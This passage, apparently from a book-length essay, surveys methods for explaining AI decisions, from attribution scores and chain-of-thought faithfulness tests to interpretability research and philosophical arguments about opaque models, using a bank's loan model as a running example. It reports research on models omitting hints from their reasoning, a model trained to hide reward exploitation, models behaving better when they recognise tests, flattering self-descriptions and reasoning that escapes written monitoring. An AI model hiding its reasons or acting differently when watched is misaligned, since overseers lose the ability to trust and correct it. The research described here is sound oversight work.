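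The proof makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary around the applicant's value, and the comparison group includes values outside the range in question. Second, the family of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a simple piecewise-linear shape elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. In a linear model, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so anyone who knows that difference can work out the weight, unless the difference is zero. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients when the change in the input is very small, because a gradient measures the effect of such a change. The most useful exception is to run the model repeatedly instead of relying on scores. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if a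 model's output changes smoothly enough, about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect of a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, which is the difficulty the bank had with its 10⁴⁰ possible applications.

Training may never produce the awkward models used in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether each method's scores predicted the result. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. No method clearly beat guessing on images, but these results are less damaging than the tabular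 ones because the researchers scored individual pixels, while people who read heatmaps look at whole regions.

Researchers made this mistake in a 2021 *Nature* study on cancer trial design. They concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. By the theorem, a value near zero does not guarantee this. Their conclusion may still be right, but they would need to drop each criterion and recalculate to know.

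Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order). The bank's records of young borrowers with short credit histories illustrate the argument. One model that fits those records relies only on age, and another relies only on credit history. A faithful ranking puts age higher for the first model and credit history higher for the second. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models because they fit equally well, so no ranking that orders the two inputs can be both faithful and stable.

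A bank can accurately explain each version of its model and still give different reasons for the same decision after retraining. An applicant who applies before and after the retraining with the same details might be refused both times, mainly because of age the first time and credit history the second.

### When the methods are useful

Defenders of these methods can rightly reply that the theorem about complete and linear methods concerns one use of the scores. It does not affect someone who wants to divide a model's output among the inputs relative to a stated comparison group, which is what Shapley values were designed for. Experiments also support using gradients or LIME on small models for tabular data, provided developers check the methods on their own model.

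The most convincing successes come from debugging. Heatmaps led researchers to the source tag on the horse photographs, and editing the tag out confirmed that the classifier used it. The heatmaps only had to suggest what to test. Even a method that is wrong half the time could be useful for this, since a wrong suggestion leads only to a failed experiment. An applicant who receives a single explanation in a letter and cannot run the model has no way to test that explanation.

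Counterfactuals do better on this point because the bank can verify them before it sends the letter, but their omissions are harder to notice. A letter can correctly state that 10,000 more income would have led to approval, yet omit that a different postcode would have too. The letter also describes a change only to the income entered on the form. If the applicant earns the extra money by changing jobs, their time in the current job drops to zero, and the model may refuse them again.

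### Can a language model report its own reasons?

People can simply ask a language model to explain its decision, and many models also write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model produces this text one token at a time, like all its other output, rather than recording its computation. The text can influence the answer, but so can things that don't appear in it.

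Researchers test whether a model's explanation shows what it weighed by planting a hint in the prompt. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude this way in 2023. In one experiment, they arranged the sample questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

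In the usual version of the test today, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, keep the cases where the model switches to that option, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

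In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 models with downloadable weights and 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, not counting a variant that only reordered the options, and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. It also depended on the kind of hint and on how Young counted disclosures. In one count, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. The other count searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

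| Hint | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement | Disclosed, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in a hidden answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the row about the professor, the result depends heavily on the definition. Nearly every response mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half acknowledged that the professor's view had determined the answer. A person may similarly mention a colleague's opinion and then argue as if it had made no difference.

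Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicitly worded hints, a looser standard for disclosure and possible updates to the model. So no single figure can serve as the honesty rate of a model's reasoning. The experiment may also count some switches that the hint did not cause, since a model could switch to the hinted option by chance when its answer is uncertain.

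The hint appeared much less often in the final answers than in the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, it appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so brevity may explain much of the gap. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer would miss the reason.

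Hints are also an artificial test. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a result for one sort of influence may not apply to another. Some researchers at OpenAI, whom Young also cites, argue that a chain of thought can be informative even if it does not match the computation. That is reasonable for someone looking for signs of trouble, because any sign that appears is useful. But the refused applicant needs the reason that mattered, and an account that omits it in a quarter of cases does not reliably provide it.

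### What models say they would do

A bank might also ask a language model a general question, such as whether it would change its assessment if an applicant pushed back. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether answers to such questions describe the particular model that gives them. They measured how 12 models and model settings behaved in nine evaluations of bias, deception, rule-breaking and other behaviour. In one, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each school or university subject. They then asked the models to predict these rates.

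The models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their measured behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, and 0.35 for the average of what *other* models predicted about themselves. If models had special knowledge of their own tendencies, their predictions about themselves should have been the most accurate.

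Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's self-description is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. In the evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Leading models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, though the margin of error does not rule out a small advantage. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour made its predictions somewhat better, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning. The study tested forecasts of general tendencies, and a model that is bad at those could still report correctly why it gave one answer. Still, the study and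 the hint experiments together give a bank little reason to accept a model's account of itself without checking. The bank would learn more by changing one detail of the application and running the model again.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Even an honest chain of thought shows only the steps that the model wrote down, and models need to write down less than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, had models solve maths problems without any written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would, by estimate, take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

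The institute also asked models to reason in writing while leaving out specified content. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, and the institute gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

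OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their base model has a lower perplexity. Some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Developers pursue lower perplexity for its own sake, so written reasoning will probably become a less complete record of a model's reasoning unless they act to prevent it.

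How much an explanation reveals depends on the task. If a problem is too long for a model to solve without writing, at least some of the necessary work has to pass through the text, where a reader has a better chance of finding it. When the model can easily solve a problem without writing, it may have computed the answer before the first word of its explanation, and whatever led to that answer is in its hidden states.

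## How much of a model's inner workings can researchers read?

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out how a model computes its answers by studying its weights and hidden states, much as a programmer might reconstruct a program from the instructions a machine runs. The method is easiest to follow in a model designed for it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. It has 40,960 neurons in five layers, and at each token only the eight most active neurons in a layer can pass on a result, which forces the neurons to specialise.

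When a story begins "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. To find out why, the researchers collected the texts that activate each neuron most strongly. For example, one neuron responds to a character's hunger, and others respond to single words such as "something". The researchers then looked for a *circuit*, a small group of neurons that together produce the answer, and found one with 11 neurons.

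The researchers tested the circuit by switching neurons off, or setting their outputs to zero. "Eat" kept 95% of its original probability when every neuron outside the circuit was off, and about 20% when only the circuit was off. Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce the prediction.

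### Why neurons seemed to do unrelated jobs

No rule makes the neurons in an ordinary network specialise, and many respond to seemingly unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, which they call *polysemantic*, make circuits hard to read, because a strong connection from the cat-and-car neuron might concern cats, cars or both.

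The leading explanation has been *superposition*. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this occurs when a network represents more features than there are numbers in its list of activations. The network gives each feature a direction, meaning a particular mixture of those numbers, instead of a number of its own.

Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is in French, is about football or is in capital letters. It could use these directions:

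- French: (1, 0)
- football: (−0.5, 0.87)
- capitals: (−0.5, −0.87)

The directions for the three features point to the corners of a triangle. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two numbers in the model's state by the matching numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. A French text puts the model in the state (1, 0), so the check gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the model has stored three features in two numbers without an error. But anyone who studied only the first number would find that it reacts to all three features.

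This works only if the features rarely occur together. A French text about football gives the state (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for French and football each return about 0.5, half the proper strength. If all three features are present, the directions cancel out and the model records none of them. A state with thousands of numbers instead of two has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, so any two interfere only slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that they packed in extra features this way when each feature was rare.

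### Separating the mixture

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a second network, usually much wider than the layer it studies, which takes a hidden state x and computes

h = TopK(W₁x + b)

x̂ = W₂h

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, and the constants b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only a few entries of h can be active at once, the autoencoder does best if each entry stands for a pattern that recurs in the data. Each column of W₂ is then a candidate feature direction, as *Methodological disaster zone* explains. In the example, the columns would be the three directions above, and the French text's state of (1, 0) would become (1, 0, 0), which is easy to read.

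Anthropic used a closely related technique to trace whole computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using about 30 million features, and then worked out how the features active on one prompt affected each other.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to activate features that promote the word "Austin". So the model seemed to work out the state before the capital. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put in California features from a similar prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

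The researchers also found a case in which the model's explanation of its own working was wrong. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose the prompts themselves, so the share could be lower for prompts from customers. Anthropic said that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

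These second networks are imperfect copies. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model's predictions become when the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders replaces its hidden state at one layer. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Whatever the autoencoder leaves out could include the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

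Researchers also rarely know the right features, so they cannot check whether an autoencoder has found them. The children's-story model is an exception. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers and configured it with the number of neurons in the layer and the number active at a time. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the true directions had an average similarity of only 0.465 to their closest matches. A *transcoder*, which learns to reproduce what a layer does to its input rather than just the layer's output, reached 0.709.

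In 2025 several groups reported that sparse autoencoders did badly at practical tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A *linear probe*, a simple additive formula fitted to the hidden states of labelled examples, worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt it had not been fitted to. A single autoencoder feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

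Thomas Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders have a problem like the one with heatmaps from random networks. When the researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

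The DeepMind comparison is evidence against using sparse autoencoders when people know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. A bank that wanted to detect complaints in its letters, for example, should use a probe. But nobody can fit a probe for a behaviour they have not thought of, so an autoencoder could still be useful for finding unexpected behaviours, even if it is worse at everything else.

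### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this effort had been unnecessary. Cammarata had helped discover the original examples of polysemantic neurons, but now holds that researchers misread them and that people can study most neurons directly.

The essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90% of these outputs had one main job, often with smaller related ones, and about 7% had two related jobs. Another 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

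According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Cammarata looked again at the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata explains other cases by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one job and develops others from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated.

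The most controlled evidence comes from image models. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but 99% to 100% of those in the retrained version were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of many for particular kinds of car. These neurons did not mix unrelated things, although the superposition hypothesis suggests they would.

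The 1.7% and 90% figures can't be compared directly, because the model, the tools and the standard all changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations an auditor counts and on what counts as one thing. The idea of offshoots adds to this problem, since a patient observer can connect almost any two subjects in a few small steps. A better test of a description is whether it predicts when the neuron will fire.

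*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports such tests. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, another model could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Random texts make this comparison easy, because a description that only names the right subject is usually enough.

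A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. The agents also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about how the neurons behave. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

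Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the same view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

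Other results fit the older view better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, single neurons gave people less clear and less complete explanations than *principal components*, which are mixtures of neurons that capture the main variation in a layer's activity. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet is an old design with faults that later architectures fixed.

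That answer does not cover the experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer to imitate a layer of their specialised model. Each neuron in the compressed version mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Compressing a network can therefore produce superposition, though a layer trained to imitate an unusually wide one may be a poor guide to what ordinary training produces.

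Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way to reconcile the findings. Each layer of a language model adds its results to the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that carries information to later layers. Linsefors expects superposition in the stream, where the need to compress is greatest, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

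### How many neurons does one prediction need?

A model with readable neurons could still be unreadable as a whole if every prediction depended on too many of them. Goodfire reported that few neurons matter at any one time. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons, and the 92.2% refers only to neurons in the chosen blocks.

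A 2.9% rise in loss is not trivial. For a model with a loss of 2, it would be about 0.06, slightly more than the difference the scaling formula gave between Gopher and Chinchilla. A model can also lose a particular skill while its average loss rises only slightly.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the result holds for other models. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, and measured how many neurons each had to keep at every token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the four families without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still went up.

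| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even when researchers can read individual neurons, reading a whole decision takes far more work because so many neurons are involved. A person who spent ten seconds on each neuron's description would need 33 days to get through the neurons behind one token of the largest Gemma model's output. AI agents could read much faster, and many of those neurons probably do routine work that an auditor could skip.

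inneratom-ai also corrected Goodfire's own figure. Goodfire had left untouched a block of neurons that is always on. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%, although 12% are enough if all of them compete in one ranking. None of this tests the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job.

The critics mainly object that labels for neurons are only a small part of understanding a model. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly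 changes the big picture. He also objects that it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons for which someone can say roughly what they respond to. Hilton's is the share of the computation that anyone can explain, and it is a rough judgement because there is no agreed unit for measuring that. The center's failure to fully explain its own 432-weight network is a reason to take Hilton's estimate seriously.

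Even with perfect labels, researchers would still have to explain the connections between neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network like a program, from its weights alone. This is difficult because all components communicate through the same crowded residual stream. Two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them only because their directions overlap. Someone reading the weights might conclude that one feature controls the other when the connection is useless or even slightly harmful.

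Cammarata has accepted part of the criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata thinks that some people have taken the claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Small groups, and the prompts they leave unexplained

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much such combinations can explain. The researchers, most of whom work at Goodfire, ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded, for each one, the neurons in every layer that most influenced the predicted token. They then grouped neurons that kept appearing together, without deciding in advance what behaviour to look for.

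They found thousands of groups, which they call communities. The table shows how switching off four of these communities changed the model's most likely next word.

| Job of the group | Neurons | End of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a word that can follow "an" | 6 | "services play an" | essential | crucial |
| Choose "is" or "are" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
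| Add | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |
| Multiply | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |

The team studied the "an" group most closely. On a random sample of prompts that ended in "an", the model gave its top choice an average probability of 0.57. Switching off the group's six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average, while switching off six random neurons had little effect. The researchers then switched off nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, leaving on only the group and four neurons that are among the most influential for more than 20% of prompts. This changed the probability by only 0.08.

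Switching off any one of the six neurons made almost no difference because the others compensated, even though one of them could perform most of the group's task alone. A researcher who switched them off one at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered. But in a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron was enough to ruin the prediction.

These groups of neurons partly explained 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A prompt counted as partly explained if one group of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers. When the team required at least 12 layers, the share fell to 3.3%.

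The other 89.7% of prompts remain unexplained. Some of the model's computations may not rely on small groups. Shilov and colleagues also note that the method examines only the last token of each prompt and, in any one search, assigns each neuron to a single group. It also needs enough examples of a behaviour to find the group behind it. Small groups may therefore explain more than the 10.3% of prompts found in this search.

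Most of what the groups explain is routine. A language model classified the groups by what they seemed to do, and common phrases and the suppression of particular words accounted for about half of the explained prompts. Retrieval and computation, which are probably closer to what a bank would want to check in a lending decision, accounted for 2.9%. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) also gives some support to working with groups, since features built from neurons that fire together steered three families of language models better than sparse autoencoders did.

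### Has reading the internals revealed behaviour that tests missed?

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls that in an early paper on language model circuits, from 2021, researchers hoped to identify new safety problems and perhaps even anticipate those of models that did not yet exist.

In at least one clear case, researchers have understood an image model's neurons well enough to predict an unusual failure. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They found individual neurons that responded to a photograph of something, a drawing of it and its written name. This suggested that a written word might override the rest of a picture. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, the model classified it as an iPod with a probability of 99.7%. An ordinary set of test photographs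 would probably not have included a labelled apple.

With language models, most of the evidence comes from *auditing games*, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong. The three with access to the weights and training data all found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it. The extra access helped, but it included the training data, so the result does not show how much the teams learned from the model's internals.

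*AuditBench* (2026) compared tools more directly, using 56 language models with planted behaviours that questioning did not reveal. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for inspecting the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not help when the agent had to decide how to use them.

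Fine-tuned models are easier to examine, because an auditor can compare each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made this comparison on models that had hidden triggers, emergent misalignment or preferences acquired through subliminal learning, and it helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. A bank that fine-tunes an open model on its letters has both versions and could run the same check. But neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches.

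Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had tried to make forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Examining the neurons helped show that most of the methods appear to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone might later find a way to bring it back. That possibility matters for foreseeing what the models could do, but a test of the knowledge would miss it, because the lower scores would suggest that the knowledge was gone.

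Developers have also begun to use internals when they assess new models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, was published with the model in September 2025. It addresses the worry that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. The researchers found internal directions associated with such recognition and suppressed them. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, so the ordinary results had made it look somewhat safer than it was. This behaviour arose in a commercial model without being planted, but the researchers already had reason to look for it because the model had sometimes written that it thought it was being tested.

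OpenAI's toxic persona feature also gave an early warning, but the researchers had found it by studying models that were already misaligned. In both cases people knew roughly what they were looking for. An auditor with only a list of neuron descriptions would have to recognise which of a million ordinary-looking entries will combine to cause trouble. Checking every possible input would also be mathematically difficult.

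The descriptions also depend on the texts that researchers run through the model. If a bank's model behaves differently only when a letter contains a certain password, and none of the texts include it, a neuron that detects the password may seem to do nothing, or researchers may label it based on its weaker activations. The agents that wrote texts to make neurons fire harder than any known example could help, because they aren't limited to the collected texts. Tigges and colleagues used these agents to check descriptions of neurons in an ordinary model, which is easier than finding a trigger someone has deliberately hidden.

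## When is it reasonable to rely on a model that no one can explain?

Suppose a bank has used a neural network to score loan applications for five years. Its predictions have been about as accurate as the bank hoped, but nobody can explain how it combines the facts on a form, and studying its internals would not yet reveal much. Several philosophers hold that a good record can be reason enough to rely on such a model.

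### Arguments from a good record

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed *computational reliabilism*, at first for computer simulations. They hold that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They also hold that people can establish that a process is reliable without following its steps. If both claims are true, people can be justified in believing the results of a model that no one can explain.

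Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a model is reliable. First, the bank could check that the software does what its designers intended and that its scores match later repayments. Second, it could test whether small changes to the model alter the results. Third, it could look at how similar models have performed elsewhere. Fourth, it could ask experienced lenders to judge the design and the results.

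The ethicist Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. He argued that doctors are right to prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because experience and trials show that they do. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but its mechanism was unknown until the 1970s, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. London sees an accurate diagnostic model as similar to such a drug, so doctors may use it without an explanation, and insisting on one could deprive patients of a better diagnosis.

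The weak point is the second premise. A drug trial gives the drug to some patients and withholds it from others, then compares what happens to them, whereas an ordinary test of a model checks only whether its predictions match old records. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have passed such a test. A trial in which hospitals acted on its advice could have exposed the danger, so London's argument is strongest for models that have been tested in such trials.

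John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque models apply a double standard. Human decision-makers cannot fully explain their decisions either, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. People accept those decisions anyway if the reasons are of a familiar, practical kind. The same kind of reasons should be enough from a model, unless some relevant difference justifies a stricter rule.

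In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) makes a similar argument about research. If scientists could take responsibility only for conclusions when they understood everything that led to them, they could not take responsibility even for their own conclusions. Scientists rely on outside checks, such as repeating experiments, and developers can check models in comparable ways.

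Peters concedes that people can bring their later behaviour into line with the reasons they have given. A loan officer who refuses one applicant over two missed payments may feel bound to refuse the next applicant who has missed two, whereas an after-the-fact explanation doesn't constrain a model's later decisions in this way. People also have long experience of how other people go wrong, but few would expect a classifier to mistake a Ferrari for a horse. A single model also repeats its mistakes across every branch, whereas fifty loan officers would each make different ones. These differences are good reasons to test a model more thoroughly than a loan officer, but that testing may be enough without an explanation.

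### When the output is only a suggestion

Relying on an opaque model is safest when nobody has to take its output on trust. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, where scientists come up with ideas, and the *context of justification*, where they support them. Duede argues that opacity causes trouble when a model's output is itself the claim that needs support, but that scientists often use an output only to suggest a hypothesis, which they then establish by other means. In those cases, Duede concludes, opacity does not weaken the finding.

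Duede's main example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its *signature*, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then used gradients to estimate which measurements mattered most, combined the top three into a new quantity, and conjectured a formula that linked it to the signature. They found counterexamples to their first formula, but proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so a misleading gradient would have wasted their time but wouldn't have made the result false.

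People can also check a model's outputs when there are too many to study each one in depth. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a search for asteroid trails in the Hubble telescope's archive. Volunteers labelled a first batch of images, and a network trained on their labels found 2,487 possible new trails. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of them and could leave out the rest, nearly a third, without harming the catalogue. But checking these results does not reveal which trails the network missed.

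Duede's defence does not cover the bank, because the bank uses the model's output as its decision. For such uses, Duede is stricter than the reliabilists and writes that accuracy on test data usually falls short of what most disciplines accept as justification. Durán and Formanek could reply that they also ask for robustness, a history of use and expert judgement. The dispute then depends on how well all this evidence applies to new cases.

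### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black boxes. A separate explanation of a black box only approximates it, so the explanation may be wrong about what the model did. Rudin also holds that for most such decisions, developers can build a model that people can understand and that is about as accurate, because when many models perform equally well, at least one is usually simple.

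Rudin's best-known evidence concerns the court risk score COMPAS. A program that searches for short lists of rules produced a list that uses only age, sex and number of past offences. For example, it predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three past offences. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which may use more than a hundred pieces of information.

In Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin describes an earlier project to predict faults in New York's power grid. The data included barely legible repair notes and cable records from the 1880s. A black-box method recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to simple models, the engineers could read them and point out mistakes in the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above the black box's. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the engineers never corrected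 the data for the black box, but they could help only because they could read the model.

Rudin and colleagues have also proved that, under general conditions, simple models do as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Whether people repay a loan depends partly on illness, divorce and other events that a lender can't predict from an application form. If a model is wrong about 30% of borrowers, its measured error on a test of 1,000 loans will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points by chance. For a model that is wrong about only 2%, the figure is about 0.4. Noise therefore makes it harder to show that a complex model is better than a simple one.

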